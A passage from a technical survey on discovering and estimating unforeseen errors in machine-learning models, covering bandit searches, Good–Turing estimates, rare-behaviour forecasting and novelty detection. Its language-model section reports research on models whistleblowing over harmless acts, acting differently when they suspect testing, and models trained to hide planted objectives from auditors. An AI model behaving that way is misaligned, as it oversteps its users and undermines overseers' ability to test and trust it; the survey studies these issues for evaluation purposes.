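- 10,000 sentences that it had to label as subjective or objective;
- 50,000 Amazon reviews, with training on reviews of electronics and testing on reviews of books;
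- 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, with only black dogs and no black cats in the training half.

They measured each method's regret, which is the utility it lost compared with a search that always picked the group with the highest expected utility. The whole method had less regret than checking at random, checking the least confident of the confident predictions, or checking the cases least like the training data, although that last approach needs the training data. When they compared bandit rules on the same groups, theirs did best on three collections, and an existing rule with a well-chosen discount did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. Among the photographs, the algorithm kept returning to a group of brown dogs and soon used up a group of white chihuahuas. It seldom returned to the white cats, which the classifier mostly got right.

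A budget of 20% requires a lot of checking. A hospital with 100,000 confident diagnoses would have to confirm 20,000 of them, some with expensive tests.

The method depends on the two earlier assumptions that confident errors cluster and that the available features can reveal the clusters. If the errors are scattered, like the blue balls in the urn, finding one doesn't help predict where the next will be, and the algorithm does no better than checking at random. If the errors cluster by something that nobody recorded, as at the health centre without a CT scanner, the algorithm can't use the pattern either.

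The experiments made these assumptions easy to satisfy. In three of the four collections, Lakkaraju and colleagues created the gap themselves by using features in the data, such as colour, to choose which cases to remove from the training data. The test data still contained plenty of cases of the same kind. The Amazon reviews are better evidence, because nobody chose in advance which book reviews an electronics classifier would get wrong, but even there the searchers had many book reviews to search.

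### Finding the same mistake again

Bansal and Weld object that this utility is the same for the tenth white chihuahua as for the first brown dog. The algorithm is rewarded for staying wherever it has already found errors, so an evaluator could use her whole budget documenting one blind spot. They tested this on their own version of the cat-and-dog task, in which the critical class was "dog" and the training photographs contained no black cats. Most of the first five errors that an ideal bandit search would return were mackerel tabbies near a cage.

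The search had found a failure that nobody created on purpose, since these were not the black cats that Bansal and Weld had taken out. The reason may be that many of the dogs in the training photographs were in cages.

They propose measuring how much of the test data the discovered errors help to explain. If S is the set of confident errors found so far, its utility is

U(S) = sum over all x of c(x) × (the highest similarity between x and any error in S),

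where x runs over the confident predictions of the critical class and c(x) is the model's confidence. Similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. Each input counts only its most similar error, so a second error just like the first adds hardly anything.

In the white dog example, suppose the classifier labels 60 white dogs and 30 brown dogs as cats, all with 90% confidence. Suppose also that two different dogs of the same colour have a similarity of 0.8, and dogs of different colours have a similarity of 0. The first white dog the search finds adds about 43 to the utility, a second white dog adds about 0.2, and the first brown dog adds about 22. Under the utility that Lakkaraju and colleagues used, all three finds would be worth the same.

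This utility has diminishing returns, meaning that finding an error adds no more utility later in the search than it would have added earlier. Mathematicians call such functions *submodular*, and greedy methods work well on them. A standard theorem guarantees that always picking the error that adds most would achieve at least 63% of the best possible utility, but this requires knowing where all the errors are before the search begins.

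Bansal and Weld therefore estimate the chance that each input is an error and pick the one with the largest product of that chance and its expected gain. They start from the classifier's confidence. After each check, they update the estimate for the whole cluster of similar inputs to

(λ × starting estimate + errors found in the cluster) / (λ + checks made in the cluster).

For example, a starting estimate of 10%, λ = 5 and three errors in five checks give a new estimate of 35%. This procedure has no guarantee, because any single check may find nothing.

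They had to reconstruct the same four tasks because the original code and data weren't public. On these, their search averaged 60.9% of the utility of a greedy search that knew where all the errors were but didn't necessarily find the best possible set of them. The figure ranged from 48% on the cats and dogs to 74% on the Amazon reviews. Their method also beat the bandit by 24 to 46%, which is less impressive because, as they point out, the bandit was built to maximize something else. On their measure, even checking the least confident predictions beat the bandit, while Lakkaraju and colleagues had found the opposite using a different measure, so which search is better depends on what the evaluator wants.

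An evaluator who wants a quick picture of a classifier's main weaknesses should probably prefer Bansal and Weld's measure. It favours blind spots that affect many inputs, so it would give little weight to errors on hate speech against data miners, which are the rare kind that Attenberg and colleagues set out to find. It also depends on a good way to judge how similar inputs are. For photographs, Bansal and Weld compared pixels, but a white dog on grass can share more pixels with a white cat on grass than with a white dog on a sofa. A confident error may also be one that Maurer and Bennette would expect even from a calibrated model, in which case it is not evidence about similar inputs.

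### Combining people and algorithms

An algorithm like these can only pick from the data it has. People can think of a white dog even if none of the available photographs shows one, but they may not know where to start. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) try to combine the strengths of both. As *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes it, an algorithm first learns simple rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions, and then workers try to contradict a rule. For the cat-and-dog classifier, the rule might be "if the animal is white, it is a cat", which would make nearly anyone who reads it think of a white dog.

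This works only if a short rule summarizes the classifier accurately and the worker can tell when the rule is wrong. A rule linking a cough and a shadow on the lung to pneumonia would look reasonable to most people, and would have looked reasonable to most doctors in 2018. Liu and colleagues (2020) instead had people define patterns that a program then used to pick out likely errors.

Developers who have labels for all their test data don't need an oracle, but they may still miss that a classifier with 95% accuracy fails on one small group. Automatic subgroup discovery looks for such groups. *Domino* (Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2022) uses a network that represents images and text in a shared space, so it can suggest a description of each group it finds. In a test with 1,235 subgroups on which classifiers were known to perform poorly, it correctly identified 36%.

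Others have turned the search into a public contest. In 2020, Google Research launched CATS4ML, a challenge that invited researchers and developers around the world to find images that classifiers got wrong in Open Images, a large collection of photographs. It drew 13,000 submissions, from which *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* derives a set of typical failures. The organizers wanted a harder test because ordinary test sets contain too few ambiguous images from real life. However, ambiguous images complicate the search, because people may also disagree about the right label, which makes it unclear whether the model made an error.

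Researchers also collect adversarial training examples by asking people to write questions that a model will answer wrongly. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik et al., 2021) found that models trained on these questions usually did better on other adversarial questions but worse on a varied set of ordinary questions from new sources. Ipeirotis had similar trouble when he tried to add the players' finds to his classifier, since a collection of a model's worst errors is not a representative sample of the cases it will encounter.

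### Searching for failures in language models

A language model can write anything, so a search for its failures needs a way to decide which replies are bad. Most such searches look for harmful behaviour rather than wrong labels. *Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Red-teamers seldom consider the model's confidence, so the failures they find may not be confident errors. These failures are unknown in the sense that the developers didn't know about them.

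In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used one model to write test questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier then found tens of thousands of offensive replies. People could not have read so many conversations at a reasonable price. But the search could only find replies that the classifier labeled offensive, so if the classifier missed hate speech against data miners, the search would miss it too, however often the chatbot produced it.

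Newer tools use language models as investigators. Anthropic's Petri (2025) takes a short instruction about what to look for, and a model plays users and simulates software tools in a long conversation with the system under test. Another model scores the transcript. Anthropic tried it on 14 models with 111 instructions. In some scenarios, models tried to report their organization for doing something plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Probably no one would have written a test for that particular error, so a flexible investigator can turn up surprises. But a person had written the instruction to look at how models respond to wrongdoing, and the scoring model can only score behaviour that comes up in one of the invented scenarios.

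A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. If this suspicion makes a model more careful, the search will miss failures that occur with real users. A photograph classifier doesn't have this problem, since it classifies a photograph of a white dog the same way whoever supplies the photograph.

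Researchers can test an audit by planting a problem and seeing whether the auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the known biases of the systems that score AI replies, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams who hadn't been told about this investigated the model. The three that worked it out could examine the model's internal numbers and its training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) made such tests more systematic in *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, all trained not to admit to it when asked. They found that tools which worked well on their own didn't always help an automated investigator.

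A hospital or court that buys access to somebody else's model is usually in the fourth team's position. One team is very little evidence, and current investigators are better, but the result suggests that a customer who finds nothing should not be greatly reassured.

### When a search finds nothing

A single white dog labelled as a cat proves that the classifier can make that mistake. A search that finds no errors is harder to interpret, because a safe model is only one of several possible explanations.

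Suppose a hospital searches its 2018 records for confident errors by its diagnosis program and finds none. Even a perfect search could not show how the program will handle COVID-19 patients, because the records contain no such patients. Paying people to invent difficult cases might help. A doctor could describe a patient with an unfamiliar lung infection, but she would have to guess the symptoms. The oracle can also be wrong, as the health centre's doctors would be, and then a larger budget only produces more false confirmations.

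If a thousand randomly chosen cases contain no errors, a statistician can use that to put an upper limit on how common errors are among similar cases. The same calculation doesn't work for a thousand cases chosen by a bandit algorithm, or by people offered a bonus for finding errors, because the search may have looked only in the wrong places.

Planted errors can help an evaluator estimate how many errors her search has missed. Before she starts, a colleague could secretly plant ten errors in the program. If she finds nine of them and no others, she has some reason to believe that few errors of that sort remain. But the colleague can plant only errors he can think of, and the test gives much weaker evidence about other kinds.

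## Estimating how often something unseen will turn up

Unlike planted errors, a simple count can give an estimate of how often kinds of error that nobody has thought of will appear, provided they come from the same source as the kinds already seen.

Alan Turing devised the method while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. Each Enigma key included a three-letter sequence, which the operator picked from a book that listed all such sequences in random order. McAllester and Schapire report in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that operators tended to open the book where the binding was creased, so some sequences came up repeatedly and others never did. Turing wanted to know how likely the next sequence was to be one he had already seen. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

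### Counting the kinds seen once

The *missing mass* is the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared in a sample. The Good–Turing estimate of it is

missing mass ≈ N₁ / n,

where n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

To see why this works, suppose a net brings up ten things from a stream: five mayflies, three stoneflies, a worm and a leaf. The worm and the leaf are the only things with no match among the other nine, so two of the ten would have been new to somebody who had seen only the rest. The eleventh thing comes from the same stream, so the chance that it will be new is also about two in ten. This estimate is slightly too high on average, because it describes somebody who has seen nine things instead of ten, but McAllester and Schapire show that the average excess is never more than 1/n for a sample of n things.

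Suppose a firm that makes driverless cars has logged 10,000 encounters with objects on the road, and 40 kinds of object, such as a sofa or a runaway horse, appear exactly once. The estimate is 40/10,000, or 0.4%, so the firm should expect about one new kind in the next 250 encounters, without having to guess what it will be.

The estimate gives a designer a defensible prior for the catch-all hypothesis, but it doesn't give the number of unseen kinds or help a car recognize which encounter is the new one. The unseen kinds must all be rare, because a kind that made up one encounter in a thousand would have appeared about ten times in the log.

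### How far off the estimate can be

McAllester and Schapire proved limits on the error that hold for any source. With probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ N₁/n + 4.56 × √(ln(3/δ) / n).

For 10,000 encounters and 95% certainty (δ = 0.05), the second term is about 9 percentage points. The firm estimates the missing mass at 0.4%, but this guarantee lets it be sure only that the true value is below about 10%. It would have to log about five million encounters to reduce the margin to 0.4 points. A second theorem limits the error in both directions, but with 10,000 encounters its margin is 79 points, which rules out almost nothing.

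These guarantees are very cautious. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error after n encounters is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. With 10,000 encounters, the typical error is therefore about 0.8 percentage points, even for the source that is hardest to estimate. The firm's error is probably much smaller, because a count of 40 rare things usually varies by about six from one log to the next, which changes the estimate by only 0.06 points.

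An error that is small in percentage points can be large in proportion to the true value. If the true missing mass is one in a million, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.0001 percentage points, but it would badly mislead someone planning for a billion encounters. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof by Mossel and Ohannessian that no method can keep the proportional error small for every possible source, however large the sample.

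### What has to stay the same

The derivation assumes that the observations are independent, that their source doesn't change, and that somebody can tell when two of them are of the same kind. Any of these assumptions can fail in an open world.

Encounters on the road are not independent. A car that passes a street festival may meet fifty stilt walkers in an afternoon and none for the rest of the year. If unusual things usually come in groups, few kinds appear exactly once, so the estimate is too low. The estimate is also too low if the firm's software mistakenly records every encounter twice, since N₁ and the estimate are then both zero.

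The source of the data also changes over time. A hospital's 2018 records could have given a good estimate of how often that year's patients would have a disease not yet in the records, but that estimate could not have included COVID-19, because nobody had it yet.

The third assumption is easy to overlook. The stream-insect classifier couldn't do the counting, because it labels even a leaf as an insect. Its log would contain 54 common kinds, so the estimated missing mass would be about zero. A doctor who records the first COVID-19 patient as a case of influenza makes the same mistake. Sorting too finely makes the estimate too high. If the firm treated every number plate as a separate kind, nearly every car would be a kind seen once, and the estimate would be close to 100%.

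*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) adapts the Good–Turing estimate to work without categories. It treats an observation as new if nothing in the sample lies within a distance r of it. Someone still has to choose r and a way to measure distance, and Bansal and Weld's search had the same difficulty with similarity.

### When nothing has gone wrong

Testers often care about one event, a failure, and have never seen it. Good–Turing then gives them an estimate of zero, which is no comfort. A companion rule gives an upper limit instead. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is

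(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn).

If a system fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is about exp(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure. A thousand randomly chosen cases with no errors show, with the same confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.3%.

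In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a calculation of this kind for driverless cars. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on their roads in 2013, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, Kalra and Paddock found that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Injury rates are much easier to test because human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about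 4 million miles without one would be enough.

Even 275 million miles would be enough only if neither the cars nor the roads changed. In twelve years the firm would update its software many times, and strictly speaking the early miles would then be evidence about a different car. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because test miles that wouldn't support a firm's safety claim under ideal conditions certainly don't support it under real ones. He also thinks it unrealistic to judge a car only by its miles without accidents, since nobody builds one without taking many precautions first. He and his colleagues prefer to ask how much the driving adds to the engineers' existing confidence. The safety claim then doesn't depend on test miles alone, but the engineers have to justify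 their initial confidence, and they may have overlooked something.

### Undiscovered faults in software

Software testing meets the assumptions better than driving does. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme compared this to an ecologist's search for species. A species might be a path through the program's code, and a computer can record which path each input takes. The Good–Turing estimate then gives the chance that the next input will reach something new.

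Suppose a fuzzer has run 100 million inputs without a crash, and 50 paths were each taken by only one input. The chance that the next input takes a new path is about one in two million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if no input has exposed an error, this figure is also an upper limit on the chance that the next one will, because an input that exposed an error would be a discovery too. Methods from ecology can predict how far the chance would fall if the fuzzer ran for another week, which helps a tester decide when to stop.

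The limit applies only to inputs from the same fuzzer. Many fuzzers also generate more inputs like those that triggered new behavior, so the distribution of inputs changes during the run. More seriously, an attacker doesn't choose inputs as a fuzzer does. Someone who has read the code may easily find an input that a random generator would produce only once in two million tries.

### Facts that appear only once

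The same count shows why some language models must produce falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider facts that follow no pattern, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. If such a fact is missing from the training data, nothing else in the data reveals it.
2. The missing mass of these facts is about equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data.
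3. A model that predicts text well gives claims it has never seen about as much probability, in total, as they have in real text.
4. The model can't tell which of the unseen claims are true, and the false ones are far more numerous.
5. So when the model writes claims of this type, it produces falsehoods at a rate close to the missing mass.

The third step assumes calibration in a special sense, which concerns how often the model writes a claim: among the claims that it produces with a given probability, the average probability in real text is the same. In its simplest form the theorem states that, with probability at least 99%,

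rate of falsehoods ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny for a large collection and a type of fact with vastly more false versions than true ones. If half the posts about people's lunches report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model will make up about half the lunches it writes about.

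Kalai and Vempala assume that the world doesn't change and that documents are independent and true and contain at most one such fact each. Real data are messier, which would probably mean more falsehoods. They also assume that, after training, every unseen claim is about equally likely to be true. A model can do better than this assumption allows when facts follow a pattern, such as a person eating the same sandwich every day. The theorem doesn't cover arithmetic, where there are rules to learn, or facts that appear many times. Invented references are among the best-known failures of language models, but other documents usually cite a published article repeatedly, so these errors must have another cause, such as the model's limited capacity.

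Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". They asked one model for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. For questions like this their bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that answer a question whose answer appears only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. For birthdays E is 364. If s is 20%, a calibrated model trained on 100 million examples must get at least 18% wrong. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 12 percentage points, so the guarantee drops to 8%. The people whose birthdays appear once need not be the ones the model gets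 wrong. They indicate how many other people's birthdays don't appear at all.

Kalai and colleagues point out that falsehoods are still avoidable. A program with a list of known answers and a calculator would never produce any if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. It would be badly calibrated in their sense, because it would not produce claims that are common in real text. The bounds apply to *base models*, which are trained only to predict text. Developers then train them further, and Kalai and colleagues think falsehoods persist after this stage because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". They suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

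Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier bound and reduced falsehoods by deliberately making models less calibrated, so that the models put more probability on facts they had learned well. They note that the miscalibration term depends on the true distribution of facts, which nobody can observe for real text. They therefore use the theorem to show how the quantities are related, not to compute a minimum rate of falsehoods for a particular model.

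An unknown birthday is a fairly mild case of ignorance. The model can represent all 365 dates, including the right one, so the birthday is a known unknown even if the model confidently outputs a wrong date. The theorem estimates how often such gaps will occur, but it doesn't cover a disease that no document has described.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Developers of language models also worry about harmful replies too rare to appear in testing. They might try a few thousand questions before release, while users send billions afterwards. By the 3/p rule, a million harmless replies show only that harmful ones are rarer than about three in a million. At a billion replies a day, that would still allow up to about 3,000 harmful ones.

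Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of a small test by measuring how close each question comes to causing a failure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a question that it refuses today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. They call the chance of this the question's *elicitation probability*, p, and they forecast the highest p among n future questions in four steps:

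1. Estimate p for each of the test questions, by asking repeatedly or by reading off the probability the model gives to a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of questions that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the point where S is 1/n, and convert the score there back into a probability.

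Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has an elicitation probability of 10⁻¹² and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the number of questions by ten has halved the exponent. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will be at 10⁻³, and the riskiest of 100,000 at about 3%. A developer could therefore anticipate a problem even if the model refused every question in the test. This extrapolation is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

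They tried this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic's Claude models of the time. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, this figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For convenience, most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence, although it can give the same dangerous advice in many other words.

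Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, criticize this reliance on hand-made substitutes and measure harmful replies in general. When they tried each of 313 harmful requests once on Llama-3.1-8B, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they tried each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. To avoid so many tries, they sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain harmful reply 100 times as often as the original, each such reply counts as a hundredth of one. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, for which plain sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many. They also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful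 reply by several orders of magnitude, so one wording is a poor guide to what users will get. They could, however, use estimates for many requests to predict the average and worst risk on requests they hadn't tested.

All these forecasts need test questions that resemble the ones users will send. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where they differ, and they acknowledge that people who want harmful answers may change their questions to suit the model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method can fail even when the test questions and the later ones come from the same source. Suppose one question in a hundred million is of a kind that makes the model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million questions will probably contain none of these, while ten billion questions from users will contain about a hundred. The line then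 describes only the other questions, and the forecast can be far too low. When they used real prompts marked as toxic to forecast how often a reply would begin with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that no forecaster can do well if a model's behaviour on common questions reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, so they propose changing the model. During training they repeatedly divide a large set of tasks into a small test and a large mock deployment, forecast the second from the first, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They block adjustments that would make any task riskier, since a model that always failed would also be predictable. This cut the squared error of the forecast on new tasks by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14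 in a simple maze with hidden traps. The rare kinds of task have to appear in the training set, however, so there is less reason to expect an improvement for kinds that nobody collected.

### Rates and harm

None of these methods estimates how much harm an unseen event will do. The bound on birthdays would count a wrong dose of medicine the same as a wrong birthday, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that overall failure rates miss much of what matters, such as negligent driving or risk shifting from one group of people to another. A fleet could cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers and still be much more dangerous to cyclists.

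A partial remedy is to count only the kinds that matter. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) adapts the Good–Turing estimate to a chosen subset of "interesting" items. If two of the 40 kinds the firm has encountered only once are dangerous, the chance that its next encounter will be with an unseen dangerous kind is about 0.02%. This works if people can recognize a danger once they have seen it. The estimate still treats all dangers as equal, and it is zero if none of the 40 is dangerous.

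To calculate the expected harm, the firm would have to multiply the 0.4% by the average harm from the kinds of object it hasn't seen, and it can't work out that average by counting the kinds it has seen. For example, two towns could both have a missing mass of 0.4%, even if the unseen objects in one are mostly litter and those in the other include children on sledges.

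## Guarantees for detecting or declining unfamiliar inputs

An estimate of how often its cars will meet new kinds of object is of little use to a firm unless the cars can react when one appears. A car that can detect an unfamiliar object can slow down before identifying it as litter or a child on a sledge. Researchers have proved several theorems about when a program can detect unfamiliar inputs, or at least decline to make predictions about them. All of the positive results require someone to supply information in advance.

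### Penalizing labels far from the data

Most classifiers divide the whole space of possible inputs among their categories, including regions where they had no training examples. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, proposed penalizing this. They call the regions far from the training examples *open space*, and a classifier's *open space risk* for a category is

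(volume of open space that gets the category's label) / (total volume that gets the label).

The computer then looks for a classifier that keeps both this ratio and the errors on the training data low.

Suppose the mayflies in the training data are 8 to 12 mm long, and a classifier labels every insect over 7 mm a mayfly. The designer counts anything within 1 mm of the training data as near and stops measuring at 57 mm. The label then covers 50 mm, from 7 to 57, and the 44 mm above 13 are open space, so the risk is 88%. If the classifier labeled only insects between 7 and 15 mm as mayflies, the risk would be 25%.

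These figures depend heavily on the designer's choices. If she had stopped measuring at 107 mm, the first classifier's risk would have been 94%, with no change to the classifier or the insects. She also has to choose what distance counts as near and which features to measure. The risk is based on volume rather than probability, so a stretch of the scale where no insect ever falls adds as much to it as an equal stretch full of unfamiliar beetles.

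In many dimensions the problem gets worse, because a linear classifier assigns everything on one side of a boundary to a category, however far away it is. Scheirer and colleagues added a second, parallel boundary, which confines the category to a slab that is still unbounded in the other directions. Later methods lower a category's probability as inputs get further from its examples. OpenMax, a method for neural networks that Bendale (2016) helped develop, does this with the network's internal features and gives the leftover probability to an "unknown" category. It limits the open space risk, but an unfamiliar image that produces familiar features still gets a familiar label.

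The measure also doesn't help the man with the fourth disease if his X-ray looks like the recorded pneumonia cases, because the X-ray then lies outside open space.

### An alarm threshold from two samples

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli, Dietterich and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for guaranteeing that an alarm will catch a chosen share of novel items, such as 95%. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability the result is nearly as good as promised. The paper's main example is the stream insects.

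Their method needs two collections of photographs. One is clean and contains only insects from the listed taxa. The other comes from the streams without labels, and a known share α of it is novel. An anomaly detector scores every photograph, and the program has to choose the score above which it raises an alarm. For any such threshold, let F₀ be the share of familiar items that score at or below it, F_a the share of novel items that do, and F_m the share of the mixed collection that does. The mixed collection consists of the other two kinds, so

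F_m = (1 − α)F₀ + αF_a,

and therefore

F_a = (F_m − (1 − α)F₀) / α.

Suppose the mixed collection has 10,000 photographs and α is 0.1, so 1,000 of them are novel. At a certain threshold, F₀ is 0.80 and F_m is 0.725. That puts 7,250 of the mixed photographs below the threshold. About 7,200 of these must be familiar, since that is 80% of 9,000, which leaves only 50 novel ones. The formula gives the same answer:

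F_a = (0.725 − 0.9 × 0.80) / 0.1 = 0.05.

An alarm at this threshold catches 95% of the novel items, even though none of them is labelled. It also rejects 20% of the familiar items, so 1,800 of its 2,750 alarms are false.

The guarantee holds even for a bad detector, but a bad detector raises more false alarms. If its scores were random, the program would have to set the threshold so low that 95% of the familiar items also raised the alarm.

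Dividing by α magnifies small errors. If the estimate of F_m is off by half a percentage point, F_a is off by five points when α is 10% and by fifty when α is 1%. The theorem therefore requires large collections. Each must contain more than

½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

items, where ε is how far the detection rate may fall short of the target and δ is the chance that it falls short by more. With both at 5% and α at 10%, a team aiming for 95% needs about 315,000 photographs in each collection to be confident of catching 90%. With α at 1%, it needs about 35 million. In practice the method does better than this. In tests on artificial data with a target of 98%, collections of 10,000 were enough to catch 97.5% of the novel items when α was 10%, and 93% when it was 1%.

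Users also have to know α or an upper limit on it. An overestimate is safe as long as novel items don't tend to score lower than familiar ones, but it makes the program reject more familiar items. If the team in the example believed α was 0.2, the same figures would give an F_a of 0.425, and the program would greatly lower the threshold to catch novel items that don't exist. In tests on real data, overestimating α by one percentage point or less raised the share of familiar items rejected by 1 to 34 percentage points. An entomologist can estimate α by sorting a random sample from the streams, but Liu and colleagues had no automatic method that was guaranteed to give an upper limit.

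The guarantee also requires later novel items to come from the same source as those in the mixed collection, although they can become more or less common. If a hospital set its threshold with unlabelled X-rays from 2018, the guarantee would cover the unlisted diseases that appear in them but not COVID-19. It also doesn't cover novel items that an adversary chooses because they score low.

### When no algorithm can learn to detect novelty

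Most detectors learn from familiar examples alone, without the unlabelled novel items that Liu and colleagues use. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied whether this can work in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* An *out-of-distribution* input comes from a different source than the training data, and they focus on inputs from unknown categories. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can get as close as we like to the best result its family of classifiers allows, for every source of novel inputs under consideration.

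No algorithm can always learn the best detector from familiar inputs alone if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look alike. Suppose half of all pneumonia patients have a certain kind of X-ray, and so do half of the patients with a disease missing from the training data. If 10% of a hospital's patients have the unfamiliar disease and the rest have pneumonia, the detector should accept these X-rays, which causes errors on 5% of all patients. If 90% have the unfamiliar disease, accepting the X-rays causes errors on 45%, so the detector should reject them. But the training data contain only pneumonia patients and are the same in both cases, so an algorithm that learns from them will produce the same detector, which will make the wrong choice in at least one case.

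Fang and colleagues turn this into a condition that must hold wherever detection is learnable. If π is the share of inputs that are novel, then

lowest total error = (1 − π) × lowest error on familiar inputs + π × lowest error on novel inputs.

A single classifier must therefore be able to do as well as possible on both kinds at once. The hospital example does not meet this condition. Accepting every X-ray gives no errors on pneumonia patients, and rejecting every X-ray gives none on patients with the fourth disease, so the right-hand side is zero. But no single classifier gets a total of zero.

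Detection can be unlearnable even if familiar and novel inputs never look alike. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version of the work, proves that in a simple setting with a finite number of possible inputs, detection is learnable only if the algorithm can choose from every possible classifier, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible records, and the number of ways to sort them into accepted and rejected has 309 digits. With that much choice, an algorithm can accept exactly the records it has seen and reject all others. This works once it has seen every record that the familiar diseases produce, which is plausible with 1,024 possible records but not with the billion that thirty facts give.

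*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method of detecting novel inputs can guarantee better results than guessing unless we assume something about which novel inputs matter. The novel inputs might be just like the ones a detector rates as most ordinary. The paper also examines why a generative model can rate images of house numbers as more probable than the photographs it learned from. The usual explanation is that the model may be right, because the most probable images need not be typical ones. The paper argues instead that the model has estimated the probabilities badly.

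The impossibility results are less discouraging than they sound, because a hospital doesn't need protection against every conceivable source of X-rays. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that some of them also depend on a strict definition of learnability. *Uniform* learnability requires one amount of data to be enough for every problem in a class, while *non-uniform* learnability lets the amount vary with the problem. Several of the negative results become positive under the second definition, and the paper gives algorithms for those cases. But a hospital that doesn't know which problem it faces may not know when it has enough data.

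### Programs that may decline

A program that can decline a case doesn't have to determine whether the case is novel, as long as it avoids giving a wrong answer. In 1988 Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan required such programs to make no errors and seldom decline, which proved too strict. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues report in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that a 1990 proof showed that even learning a rectangle under this rule takes an exponential number of examples.

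In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh proposed a different rule, called "knows what it knows" learning. Inputs may arrive in any order and from any source. For each one, the program must either give an accurate answer or return "I don't know", in which case it then receives the right answer. The guarantee is that, with high probability, every answer it gives is accurate and the number of times it declines stays below a fixed limit.

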